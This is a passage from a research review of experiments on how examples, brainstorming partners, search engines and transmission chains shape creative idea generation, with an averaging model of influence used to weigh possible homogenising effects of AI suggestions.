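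People's own average may also move. Someone who has read AI suggestions for a year may start to think of them unprompted. The 0 in the formula would then drift towards m, and the shift would grow beyond the long-run value of 0.33. The invented-word experiments tested delays of minutes, too short to show whether this happens.

Finally, the simple chain passes on whatever the last person wrote, with no selection among ideas. Volunteers in the tyre experiment ranked the six answers they saw, and websites show the ideas that earlier readers liked. Such selection can narrow a pool even when nobody imitates much. Youngblood and colleagues note that populations tend to lose variety as they concentrate on refining solutions that already work well. They also describe story chains made only of AI agents, which began as the most varied but then converged, and were overtaken in variety by networks that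 mixed people with AI agents. They suggest that people kept some continuity while the AI agents tended towards novelty. A model that gives every member the same w cannot represent that difference.

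## Experiments in which one person sees an example

Each person in a chain sees an example and then produces an idea. Researchers have tested this step in dozens of experiments, nearly all of which compare people who see examples with people who see none.

### Faulty designs

David Jansson and Steven Smith used this plan with engineering students in *Design Fixation* (1991). They asked the students to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or a cheap coffee cup that doesn't spill. Half the students saw a drawing of a possible solution. According to Smith's later summary, both groups produced the same number of designs, but the students who had seen a drawing were far more likely to use its features.

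Some of these features were faults. A measuring cup for someone who can't see the level needs an overflow, and the cup in the drawing had none. Students who saw it tended to leave the overflow out as well. Counting how many of the example's features reappear in the students' designs misses a shared omission like this one.

The coffee cup was a stricter test because the drawing showed a leaky straw and a mouthpiece, both of which the brief ruled out. The brief, reproduced in cmudrc's *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, asks for a durable cup that works with one hand. Jansson and Smith also pointed out the drawing's faults, but students who had seen it still put straws and mouthpieces in their designs. In a further experiment, the designs of students who had seen an example scored as less creative overall on measures of number, variety, originality and practicality. Professional engineers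 copied too, and *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* extends the finding to engineering design faculty.

Later experiments reused these problems, with less uniform results. When Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg told psychology students to avoid the example's faulty features, the students' designs resembled the example no more than those of students who had seen none. That warning worked, but Jansson and Smith's ban on straws had not. The experiments also differed in what people copied. Chrysikou and Weisberg's students reproduced physical details, while designers in experiments by Terry Purcell and colleagues mostly copied abstract principles. Perttula and Liikkanen suspect this is because the psychology students had no design training.

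### Invented toys and creatures

The students may have copied the straw only because it is hard to think of another way to drink from a closed cup, or because they assumed the drawing showed what the researchers wanted. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) tried to rule out both explanations by using tasks with no practical problem to solve.

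In the first experiment, 94 psychology students spent 20 minutes drawing new toys for a toy company and 20 minutes drawing new creatures for an uninhabited planet like Earth. They could not draw existing toys or animals. Before each task, 50 of the students had 90 seconds to look at three examples, which the experimenters then took away. The other 44 sat quietly. The example toys were a remote-controlled football, a racquet game that counted hits, and a pair of exercise bikes that pushed a metal ball with electromagnetic fields. All three had a ball, involved a lot of physical activity and used electronics. The three example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail.

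Smith and colleagues calculated the proportion of each student's drawings that had each feature, then averaged the three proportions into an overall conformity score. The table gives this score for all three experiments.

| Experiment | Task | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toys | .22 | .35 |
| 1 | Creatures | .11 | .24 |
| 2 | Toys, straight after the examples | .21 | .31 |
| 2 | Toys, 23 minutes later | .16 | .32 |
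| 2 | Creatures, straight after the examples | .19 | .42 |
| 2 | Creatures, 23 minutes later | .10 | .26 |
| 3 | Creatures, standard instructions | .16 | .25 |
| 3 | Creatures, "as different as possible" | .16 | .33 |
| 3 | Creatures, "ideas like these" | .16 | .44 |

In the first experiment, the examples raised the score by .13 in both tasks but did not change the number of ideas, which was about three per student in each task. Balls appeared in 31 per cent of the toys from students who had seen examples and 11 per cent of the others. For tails on the creatures, the figures were 37 and 15 per cent. The increases in electronics and four legs were small enough to be due to chance. Seeing examples roughly doubled how often students used the example features, but even students who had seen three creatures with the same three features drew creatures with fewer than one of them on average.

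The second experiment tested whether the effect fades. The 66 students in the examples group saw all six drawings at the start, did one task immediately and began the other 23 minutes later. Their creatures resembled the examples less after the delay (.26 against .42), but students who had seen no examples also drew fewer of the examples' features when creatures came second (.10 against .19). Subtracting their scores leaves an effect on creatures of .23 immediately and .16 after the delay, and on toys of .10 and .16. Smith and colleagues found no significant decline, but with only 25 students in the comparison group, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Some copying does fade quickly, as it did with the arbitrary endings in the invented names.

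The third experiment tested whether students had copied the examples to please the researchers. Eighty new students, in four groups of twenty, drew only creatures. One group was told that the examples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ideas would be preferable. Another was told that such examples restrict creativity and that their own ideas should be as different as possible. If students had already been trying to match the examples, asking for similar ideas should have changed little. But the group asked for similar ideas scored .44, compared with .25 for the group given standard instructions. The group told to be different scored .33, no lower than the standard group. Smith and colleagues concluded that the copying was unintentional.

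This experiment is the most quoted of the three and the weakest statistically. Each group had twenty students, and the difference between those who saw examples under standard instructions and those who saw none (.25 against .16) was not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ reliably in their use of antennae. Students who saw no examples put antennae on a fifth of their creatures, compared with one in twenty in the first experiment. Students who tried to be different put tails on 53 per cent of their creatures, which accounted for much of their high score.

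An instruction to be different also leaves open which features should differ. A student could give a creature six eyes and a home in a volcano, think they had followed the instruction, and never consider the tail. That would fit the success of Chrysikou and Weisberg, who named the features to avoid. It doesn't explain why Jansson and Smith's participants still included straws in their designs after being told not to.

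### Hostile creatures

An example can also pass on a theme. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed students at the University of Georgia three creatures that all had fangs, spikes and a weapon, such as a gun or a club. The captions had nothing to do with hostility, and the experimenters told the students not to copy anything from the examples. They then counted these features in the students' drawings, along with three hostile features that no example contained: horns, claws, and protective coverings such as armour or shells.

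Students who had seen the hostile creatures scored .09 for the features in the examples, compared with .01 for students who had seen no examples. For hostile features that were not in the examples, they scored .12, compared with .03. The examples therefore increased the use of unseen hostile features at least as much as the use of the features shown. Few people could have explained why, since across three experiments only 4 of the 142 who saw the hostile creatures mentioned hostility and could name even one feature that the examples shared.

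In the next experiment, some students unscrambled sentences with hostile content and saw no creatures. They scored .09 for fangs, spikes and weapons and .18 for the other hostile features, about the same as students who unscrambled neutral sentences and then saw the hostile creatures (.08 and .18). Doing both had no additional effect. In a third experiment, students who unscrambled hostile sentences and then saw neutral creatures scored only .02 and .04, apparently because the drawings they saw last overrode the sentences. Later studies have often failed to repeat the effects of such sentence puzzles on people's judgements, so the result with the drawings deserves more trust.

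Marsh and colleagues saw something creative in the horns and claws, because the students had found their own ways to express an idea they had picked up. But a researcher who counted only fangs, spikes and weapons would have missed more than half of the influence. Thomas Ward had found a related pattern when people he asked to invent creatures with feathers also gave them beaks. His participants relied on familiar animals even without examples, giving their creatures symmetrical bodies, sense organs and limbs when he asked for something beyond their wildest imagination. So a group that sees no examples is still working from examples in its own memory.

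Other experiments by Richard Marsh's group suggest that people copy less when the examples don't fit what they know. Copying was much weaker when the examples combined antennae with claws, which seldom occur together in nature. Copying can disappear when the material is completely unfamiliar. In their work on invented words, Marsh and colleagues discuss a study by Patricia Tenpenny and others in which participants and an experimenter took turns inventing alien names for things such as sports, and the participants did not reuse the experimenter's names later. Marsh's group suspected that these isolated nonsense words offered no pattern to reuse, unlike the rule-based words in their own experiments. Perttula and Liikkanen report that designers in one of their earlier studies reproduced examples most when the examples contained common ideas.

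### Examples that raise originality

Smith and colleagues counted features but did not have the drawings rated for novelty. They reasoned that an idea is less novel if it resembles an example. George, Wiley and colleagues (2019), in *Constraining or Constructive?*, tested that assumption by repeating the toy task and having the toys rated for novelty. As before, participants who saw examples tended to build the examples' features into their own toys. But their toys were rated as more novel than those of people who had seen no examples. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which participants were told to be different.

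Both results can be true. Someone who sees no examples may start from a doll or a board game, and an electronic ball game may be more unusual than either. People who copy features from the examples would then have a better starting point, so a rise in Smith and colleagues' conformity score doesn't by itself show that creativity fell. But novelty ratings of single toys don't measure how much the toys resemble each other.

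In 2020, two members of the same team asked whether people benefit from seeing which ideas are already common. An earlier study suggested they might, because people wrote better jokes after seeing unfunny ones to avoid. The new experiment gave 144 students in Chicago three minutes to list creative uses for a car tyre. Half could see five common uses throughout: a swing, a chair, a weight for exercise, something to roll downhill in, and a planter. The researchers also told half of each group to avoid unoriginal ideas, and if these students could see the five uses, they were told that those were the ideas to avoid. A use counted as original if it made up no more than 1 per cent of all responses.

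Students who saw a list of five common uses and were told to avoid them produced the most original ideas, scoring about 0.6 standard deviations above the other three groups combined. Neither the list nor the instruction reliably helped on its own, so the benefit came from knowing which ideas were common and having a reason to avoid them. Students who saw the list also repeated fewer of its ideas, the opposite of conformity, giving an average of 0.65 of the five listed uses compared with 1.77 among students who did not see it.

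This may be because a whole idea such as a tyre swing is easy to recognise as somebody else's, particularly when it is still on the screen, and the students knew they were supposed to be creative. In the creature experiments, people could easily pick up a tail shared by three imaginary animals without noticing.

A second experiment with another 144 students replaced the five phrases with photographs. This time, students who saw the examples without a warning had fewer original ideas than students who saw none. Students who were warned had about as many as those who saw none. Ideas became more original over the three minutes in the groups without photographs, as they usually do in this task, but did not clearly improve in the groups with photographs.

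The researchers suggest that pictures make an object's familiar uses more vivid, which interferes with imagining new ones. A photograph of a tyre swing also conveys things the words don't, such as the outdoors and the idea of play. Since each experiment used only one format, differences between the two groups of students could explain part of the contrast. Still, the fixation experiments by Jansson and Smith, Smith and colleagues, and Marsh and colleagues all used drawings, so their findings may overstate how much people follow ideas they only read.

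The kind of idea in the example also matters. *The impact of examples on creative design*, by Marine Agogué and others, distinguishes restrictive from expansive examples. It calls an example expansive if it adds an unexpected attribute that changes what the object is. If the task is to stop an egg from breaking when it falls from a height, a parachute would be restrictive because it slows the fall in a familiar way, while a trained eagle that catches the egg would be expansive.

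Agogué and colleagues found that people were more original after seeing an expansive example than a restrictive one, but that comparison alone can't show whether the restrictive example reduced originality, the expansive one increased it, or both. Later studies, including some by Agogué's group, compared people who saw unusual examples with people who saw none, and found that unusual examples can increase originality.

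### When the example arrives

Showing examples late might let people work out their own ideas before they borrow. In *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) expected late examples to bring the same creative benefit as early ones, with less copying. They had 81 people, recruited online and with a median age of 34, draw alien creatures in two seven-minute sessions. Participants saw three examples before the first session, before the second, before both or not at all. The examples came from Marsh's 1996 study and again shared a tail, antennae and four legs.

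Late examples did not help as expected. Drawings by people who had seen examples early or twice received average creativity ratings of 4.1 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale, while the groups with late examples or none averaged between 3.4 and 3.7. The early and repeated groups also drew more uncommon features, such as pouches and tentacles. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that an early example helps people form an initial idea, which they then refine by drawing, and that late examples pull them away from a concept they have already begun to develop.

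The early and repeated groups also drew fewer creatures, averaging 2.91 per person compared with 3.82 among people without examples. They may therefore have spent more time on each drawing, which could account for part of the higher ratings. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues, the examples did not change the number of drawings.

Perttula and Liikkanen describe an earlier experiment of their own in which half of the designers saw examples before they began and the other half saw them after working for twenty minutes. Those who saw them at the start covered significantly fewer categories of solution over the whole session. So early examples narrowed the range of solutions in this experiment and raised the ratings of single drawings in the other. The two results are compatible, since a person who develops one promising direction in detail will explore fewer directions. The choice of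 when to show examples would therefore depend on whether the goal is one good idea or a wide range.

### Results across 43 design studies

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined the results of 43 design studies in a meta-analysis. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to the examples and covered fewer categories of idea, but their ideas were more novel. People who copied the examples more closely tended to produce better solutions.

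Novelty and quality rose more when people saw fewer examples and when those examples were less common, and a single uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues propose that such an example leads people to search one remote part of a problem in depth instead of moving between parts. The link between copying and quality is a correlation, and may arise partly because good examples are both more tempting to copy and more useful when copied.

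The condition that works best for one person could be one of the worst for a whole population. If a company gives all its designers the same uncommon example, they may all explore the same unusual kind of design in depth. Each proposal would then look novel beside ordinary designs, but the proposals would vary little as a group. Giving each designer a different uncommon example could produce both depth and variety. Sio and colleagues measured the range and novelty of the ideas that people produce after seeing examples, so their results can't show how similar different people's ideas become.

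The creature and toy experiments were also brief. Participants usually had twenty minutes or less and drew three or four ideas, so most of the evidence comes from the stage when people are still using up their most obvious ideas. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that such experiments can't show whether fixation wears off as people keep working. Most participants were also students in introductory psychology courses who had no stake in what they drew. Outside the laboratory, designers look for examples themselves, and nearly all of those Kulkarni and colleagues describe worried about seeing too many.

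The creature experiments allow a rough estimate of w in the copying model from the previous section, where people either repeat an example or give their own idea. Smith and colleagues' examples all had the three features, so their score would be 1. The rise from .11 to .24 for creatures in the first experiment gives w = (.24 − .11) / (1 − .11), or about 0.15. For toys, w is about 0.17. Across the other conditions, w ranges from about 0.1 to 0.3 and is highest among students told to imitate.

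At w = 0.15, only about 2 per cent of a seed's influence would remain after two links, and a source that everyone in the chain saw would eventually shift people's ideas little more than it shifted the first person's. The weight for ideas as a whole may be larger, because counts of tails and antennae miss shared omissions and shared themes such as hostility. It may also change with practice. But people in these experiments saw only one set of examples for each task, and even Kulkarni and colleagues' repeated group saw the same three creatures twice. Nobody saw another person's response to the examples, so the experiments could not show whether influence builds up from one person to the next.

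## Experiments in which people share ideas in groups

When people think aloud together, each person's ideas become examples for the others within seconds. The advertising executive Alex Osborn believed that this made groups more inventive. In *Applied Imagination*, he recommended brainstorming, in which members suggest as many ideas as they can, welcome wild ones, improve and combine each other's ideas, and criticise nothing. In the 1957 edition, he claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas when brainstorming in a group as when working alone.

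Four people will usually list more ideas than one, so researchers test Osborn's claim that working in a group helps by comparing real groups with nominal groups, which have the same number of people working alone. They pool the lists from each nominal group and count each idea once. Donald Taylor and two colleagues made this comparison in 1958, with four people per group and 12 minutes per session. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones, the opposite of what Osborn had claimed. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

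This shortfall could occur even if people didn't influence each other's ideas. Only one person can talk at a time, so the others have to wait their turn to share ideas, which Diehl and Stroebe call production blocking. Members might also keep quiet for fear of what the others will think, or make less effort because the group gets the credit for every idea (free riding).

### Waiting for a turn

To test for free riding, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 boys from a high school in Tübingen to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. The boys worked for 15 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. Some expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas, and others expected them to assess only the pooled ideas of four people. Expecting personal assessment raised output from 24 to 32 ideas in real groups and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups, which pooled the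 ideas of four boys working alone. But under either instruction, the nominal groups produced more than two and a half times as many ideas as the real groups. They also had more good ideas, although their average idea was no better.

Fear of judgement greatly reduced the number of ideas people produced when working alone. Thirty-six psychology students suggested ideas on two topics each. Those who believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating them, or that other students would watch a recording in class, averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for those who expected no such audience. If fear also explained the poor results of groups, outside judges should reduce output less in groups, because the members already have one another to worry about. In a third experiment, with 64 students, Diehl and Stroebe found only a weak tendency in that direction, but with sixteen groups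 spread over eight conditions, they could easily have missed such an effect. Real groups again produced about half as many ideas as nominal groups (41 against 82).

The fourth experiment made some people wait to speak even though they sat alone. Sixty students, in groups of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. In three of the five conditions, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and four lights that showed who was talking. Some of these students could speak only when nobody else was speaking, and some of those could also hear the others through earphones.

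| Condition | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Face-to-face group | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing nothing | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time, hearing nothing | 102.7 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106.0 |

Students who had to wait their turn produced fewer than half as many ideas as students who did not, even when they could not hear the others. Most of the shortfall in ordinary brainstorming therefore seems to come from waiting. The total was lower when students could hear the others (38 ideas, against 46 when they could not), but with three groups per condition this difference was not statistically significant.

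The face-to-face groups had not simply run out of time, since they talked for only 73 per cent of their sessions. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind, so they can't develop new ones while they wait to speak. But in this experiment they counted each group's ideas without measuring how similar they were, so the results can't show whether hearing other people makes ideas more alike.

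### Ideas from a partner

Typing removes most of the waiting because everybody can write at once. Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith, who also worked on the spill-proof coffee cup study, used a chat window to study how other people's ideas affect a person who doesn't have to wait. In their three experiments, undergraduates had 20 minutes to list ways to improve Texas A&M University (Fradera, 2011, *Stuck on your ideas*). There were 160 participants, according to RapidBI's *Group think limits brainstorming benefits*.

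In the first experiment, half of the students could read the ideas of three other group members as they worked, and the other half worked alone. Nominal groups, which pooled the ideas of students who worked alone, covered more categories of idea and produced up to 44 per cent more ideas. Reading takes time and attention, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of that distraction from the influence of the ideas people read.

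The second experiment separated them better. Each student had one partner, who secretly worked for the experimenters and sent between one and twenty ideas from the most common categories, such as transport and food. Students who received many of these ideas covered fewer categories, rarely reached the uncommon ones and had ideas that were less novel. Yet their total number of ideas did not change significantly, because they wrote more ideas in each category they considered. Counting only the ideas, as Diehl and Stroebe did, would have shown no significant effect. Kohn and Smith call this narrowing collaborative fixation.

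In the third experiment, students received planted ideas only during the first half of the session. Some then spent five minutes on mazes before continuing. In the second half, the students who took this break produced 86 per cent more ideas and covered 57 per cent more categories than those who worked straight through. Rest alone can't easily explain this, because the break made no difference to students who had seen no planted ideas. The result fits the memory explanation, in which a pause lets the blocking ideas fade. Kohn was more cautious in his dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, which describes the findings on breaks as mixed.

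Zhou, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*, used a similar design with Chinese students, who sent ideas for improving their universities through the messaging service WeChat. In the first experiment, which had 80 pairs, pairs who could see each other's ideas covered an average of 12.6 of the 30 categories, compared with 14.1 for pairs who could not. The ideas from pairs who could see each other's were no less novel, although the novelty score only measured how rare each category was.

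Pairs produced fewer ideas when they expected other participants to judge them. Output fell from 36 ideas to 20 among pairs who worked separately, and from 30 to 22 among those who saw each other's ideas. Diehl and Stroebe had looked for this pattern, which would be expected if members of a group already fear one another's judgement. Zhou and colleagues instead think the drop was smaller for pairs who saw each other's ideas because a visible partner shares the pressure.

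In Zhou and colleagues' last experiment, 104 students worked alone, and 78 of them received four common ideas that supposedly came from a partner. These ideas had no detectable effect in the first ten minutes. In the last ten, students who had seen them and taken no break offered 1.8 fewer ideas and covered 1.1 fewer categories than students who had seen none, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Students who saw the ideas and then rested for five minutes did as well as those who had seen none. Unlike Kohn and Smith, Zhou and colleagues did not give a break to anyone who had seen no planted ideas, so rest might simply help everyone.

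### When other people's ideas help

Osborn was right that one person's idea can prompt another's. In *How the group affects the mind* (2006), Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe model idea generation as a repeated search through memory. A person activates some knowledge, for example what they know about university canteens, and then turns it into ideas. When the ideas run out, they search again. Waiting for a turn interferes with both stages, but hearing someone else's idea, such as one about parking, can bring other knowledge to mind and save them a search.

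Under this model, the effect of other people's ideas should depend on how varied they are. Nijstad and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, found that people who saw ideas from many categories covered more categories, while people who saw many ideas from a few categories had more ideas in each. Both groups also moved from one category to the next more quickly. Kohn and Smith's planted ideas resemble the second case because they all came from the most common categories, so the model predicts their students' narrow but detailed lists.

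Common ideas can still be good prompts. In *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, Leggett Dugosh and Paulus (2005) showed 160 participants either many or few ideas, which were either common or unique. Participants produced more ideas after seeing many ideas than after seeing few, and more after seeing common ideas than unique ones. A common idea probably connects to more of what a person already knows, so it is also likely to lead different people to the same ideas. These results are compatible with the meta-analysis of design studies, which found that uncommon examples increased novelty the most, because the meta-analysis measured how unusual the ideas were and Leggett Dugosh and Paulus measured how many there were.

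In 2000, Paul Paulus and Huei-Chuan Yang designed a procedure that lets people see each other's ideas without waiting to speak. As the British Psychological Society describes it, four people sit in silence and write ideas on slips of paper, each in a different colour of ink. They pass the slips around, read them and add an idea. A slip with four ideas goes to the centre of the table, and the group repeats the process up to 25 times. The members then go to separate corners and recall as many ideas as they can, which gives them a reason to pay attention to what the others write. Finally, they work alone for 15 minutes to think of more. Students who did this invented more novel uses for a paper clip than students in nominal groups, who wrote without exchanging ideas. This is one of the few experiments in which a real group has beaten a nominal one, but the procedure combines several changes,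 so the result can't show which of them mattered.

Writing in silence is also less enjoyable than talking. Paulus and his colleagues tried it with employees of a technology company. In *There's a Better Way to Brainstorm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, they say that people find silent writing awkward at first and would probably prefer to talk, although talking works less well.

*Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* also recommends exchanging ideas in writing or by computer, alternating between solitary and group work, and mixing people with different knowledge. These recommendations are based on computer simulations of memory, so they should work if people search memory the way the model assumes. In the model, a mixed group has an advantage because its members can bring up categories that the others would not have reached.

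The quality of the ideas people see also matters, at least for some people. In *The Effects of Individual Cognitive Ability and Idea Stimulation* (2006), people of high cognitive ability did better after seeing good ideas and worse after seeing poor ones, while people of low ability produced little in either case. Groups may be better at some parts of creative work than at listing ideas. Jarrett (2011), in *The much maligned group brainstorm can aid the process of combining ideas*, describes an experiment by Kohn and colleagues in which groups did better than individuals at combining existing ideas.

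### When everyone uses the same search engine

In all of these experiments, different groups saw different ideas, or could have. If one group got stuck on parking and another on food, a university that collected suggestions from both would still have some variety. Search engines, however, tend to show everyone the same results. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025) recruited 256 undergraduates to study how this affects a pool of ideas, and analysed the answers of 244.

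The students had three minutes to type as many uses as they could for either an umbrella or a shield. Half were told to use Google and half were told not to, and an assistant discreetly watched their screens. At the time, the only uses for a shield that a search returned were blocking attacks and hitting people. The first result for an umbrella was a list of ten uses, including as a walking stick and for plant care.

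Students with Google named an average of 9.72 uses for umbrellas, compared with 7.76 for students without it. For shields, the averages were 5.88 and 6.46, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Oppenheimer and Patterson then drew 10,000 random nominal groups of each size from 1 to 20 and counted the distinct uses in each. For shields, groups without Google had more distinct uses at every size. For umbrellas, groups with Google had more at sizes up to eight, and groups without it had more at nine and above.

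The umbrella result turns around because a group can count each use only once. If a fraction p of people name a particular use, the chance that at least one of k people names it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The expected number of distinct uses in the group is the sum of these chances over all possible uses. A use that half of all people name has a 50 per cent chance of appearing when one person answers, 94 per cent with four people and over 99 per cent with eight, so it adds almost nothing to the total as the group grows further. A use that 3 per cent of people name has only a 22 per cent chance of appearing with eight people, so it continues to add to the total in larger groups.

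In an invented example, Google users have 18 common uses that each person names with probability 0.5, and 22 rare ones that each person names with probability 0.03. People without Google have 13 common uses and 44 rare ones, with the same probabilities. These numbers roughly reproduce the experiment's individual averages and the group size at which the curves cross.

| People in the group | Distinct uses with Google | Of these, rare | Distinct uses without Google | Of these, rare |
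|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 23.2 | 5.3 | 23.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 28.0 | 10.0 | 33.1 | 20.1 |

One person's result depends on the common uses, and Google supplies more of them. By the eighth person, the combined lists with and without Google both include nearly all the common uses. The ninth person adds about half a new use on average with Google and about one without it.

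The students' answers fit this explanation. Thirteen of the 68 students who searched for umbrella uses gave the same first three uses in the same order, and eight others shared a different opening sequence. Thirty-one umbrella uses came from only one student each, and 20 of these came from the 55 students without Google. Carnegie Mellon University's *Study Reveals That Internet Searches Can Hinder Creativity* gives Oppenheimer's example of how the narrowing might work. Someone who is listing things that can be spread and has just seen butter and jam is more likely to add cream cheese than disease or rumours.

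That explanation does not account for the shield result. Students who searched for shield uses gave slightly rarer answers than the others, which Oppenheimer and Patterson find hard to explain. Perhaps these students lost some of their three minutes to a search that returned almost nothing, which would make the result closer to production blocking than to influence. The researchers did not record when students typed or what they searched for, so they can't check this.

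The 10,000 draws also reuse the same 244 people, which makes the curves smoother but adds no evidence. The researchers' reanalysis of an earlier experiment by Mercedes Oliva and Benjamin Storm is a better check. In that experiment, 297 people named up to five uses each for a brick, a nail, a paper clip and a safety pin, and individuals with and without Google produced equally many uses. Five coders independently sorted the answers into categories, with totals for the nail ranging from 22 to 158. For every coder and every object, groups without Google moved ahead of groups with it as group size increased. The limit of five uses helps to explain why the individuals tied, since people reached it about four-fifths of the time.

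The results for quality are less clear. Two raters scored the umbrella and shield ideas but disagreed so much that Oppenheimer and Patterson analysed each rater's scores separately. Across eight comparisons, groups without Google had more ideas rated highly effective in seven, more rated highly creative in six, and more rated highly novel in two, with five ties for novelty. In Oliva and Storm's data, 19 of the 20 ideas with a perfect creativity score came from people without Google, but this result rests on very few ideas.

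All these students searched before Google began to put AI-written answers above its results. Searches for uses of unusual objects now sometimes return plausible suggestions, so a search for uses of a shield may now give everyone a ready list, as the search for uses of an umbrella did.

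## Chains and parallel groups made only of people

In Oppenheimer and Patterson's experiment, everyone with Google saw the same search results, but no student saw another's list. In a chain, each person's answer becomes the next person's example. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 to study memory. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) compares it to the game of telephone. The first person reads a text or looks at a picture and later recalls it, the second works from the first person's version, and so on.

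Bartlett's material ranged from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. The texts became much shorter as they moved along the chain, until little more than the gist was left. The supernatural events in the folk tales made no sense to his English participants, who dropped them or replaced them with something familiar. Bartlett concluded that people who remember a story rebuild it around what they already know. Later researchers have largely confirmed this with other materials.

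A chain can reveal changes that are hard to see after only one or two people. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment with a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. People in the first two generations still passed on the contradicting details, but according to Mesoudi and Whiten, the material in such chains gradually converges on the stereotypes.

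Chains can also add content. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people read about an island where purple berries are poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks. The text described only this danger, but new norms emerged within four generations.

Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof found that descriptions of things that broke a few ordinary expectations survived retelling better than descriptions of ordinary or merely odd things. They had in mind ideas like ghosts, which think like people but walk through walls.

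### How long a planted norm lasts

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long a group would keep a belief that none of its members would have formed alone. They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. Muzafer Sherif had already shown that people who hear others exaggerate the distance give similar estimates. MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes the 1961 experiment. Without confederates, people put the movement at about 4 inches. In groups of two to four, one to three confederates posed as participants and called out 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, one member left and a newcomer joined, with the confederates leaving first. The newcomers unwittingly passed the norm on to those who followed.

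Estimates fell back towards 4 inches in every condition. Mesoudi and Whiten report that clear traces of the planted norm remained for about four or five generations after the last confederate left, while MacNeil and Sherif describe a rapid collapse. Both descriptions can be right, because each generation replaces only one person. In a group of four that began with three confederates, someone who had heard a confederate is still present two replacements after the last confederate leaves. The traces therefore lasted only one or two generations after everyone who had heard a confederate was gone.

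The number of confederates made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had expected their strongest condition to produce a norm that lasted without weakening. They suggested that each newcomer judged slightly lower than the people they learned from, as the averaging model predicts for any w below 1. They concluded that social influence alone cannot sustain an arbitrary tradition, so beliefs that last must have some value to the people who hold them.

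MacNeil and Sherif thought that the planted norm had failed because it was implausible. People's estimates normally vary over about 7 inches, while the confederates had stayed within a single inch and far from 4 inches. In their own experiment, groups of four high-school boys each made 30 judgements per generation. Three confederates gave estimates from 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12, in one condition, and from 15 to 21 inches, centred on 18, in a more extreme one. Groups that never included a confederate settled at a median of about 4.5 inches.

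| Group | Median, 12-inch norm | Judgements within 9–15 inches | Median, 18-inch norm | Judgements within 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with a confederate | 12.0 | 97% | 16.5 | 79% |
| 1st without | 11.2 | 91% | 16.5 | 63% |
| 3rd without | 10.2 | 74% | 10.5 | 18% |
| 5th without | 10.0 | 65% | 7.5 | 2% |
| 8th without | 7.5 | 27% | 6.0 | 2% |

The 12-inch norm survived much longer than the one in Jacobs and Campbell's groups. If the longest-serving boy left each time, nobody in the fourth group without a confederate had heard one, yet 72 per cent of judgements still fell in the planted range. The 12-inch norm's distance from the natural 4.5 inches halved about every six replacements, while the 18-inch norm's distance halved in slightly under three. Both would have faded at the same rate if w were the same for every example. It seems to shrink as the example moves away from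 what people would expect, as Xu and Griffiths's analysis suggests when expectations are firm. These rates are rough because there were only two groups per condition.

Karl Weick and David Gilfillan found an arbitrary practice that didn't fade. Three players each silently chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters taught the first players either an easy or a difficult one. Groups that started with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, although others were just as easy. The experimenters explained the group's procedure to each newcomer, which must have helped the practice last. Lynne Zucker likewise found that the light norm passed on more faithfully when the instructions stressed that participants belonged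 to an organisation.

A planted idea may therefore last indefinitely if it is as easy and useful as its rivals, but one very different from what people would come up with on their own may last only a few changes of membership. An idea's survival does not show that it was better than the alternatives, since the easy procedures in Weick and Gilfillan's study were interchangeable.

### Different seeds, the same ending

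In the experiments with the light, researchers introduced one kind of bias and watched it fade. Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) instead gave their chains very different starting points to see where they would end. They put 288 psychology students in Louisiana into 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. They got feedback on 50 training trials and then took a test without feedback, and each student's test answers became the next student's training material. Students never met and did not know that their answers would train anyone.

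The first student in a chain learned one of four relations between width and height. Height rose in a straight line with width, fell in a straight line, followed a U-shaped curve, or was unrelated to width. Whichever relation the first student had learned, 28 of the 32 chains reached the rising line within a few generations. Earlier studies had found that people learn this relation most easily and tend to assume it before they have any evidence.

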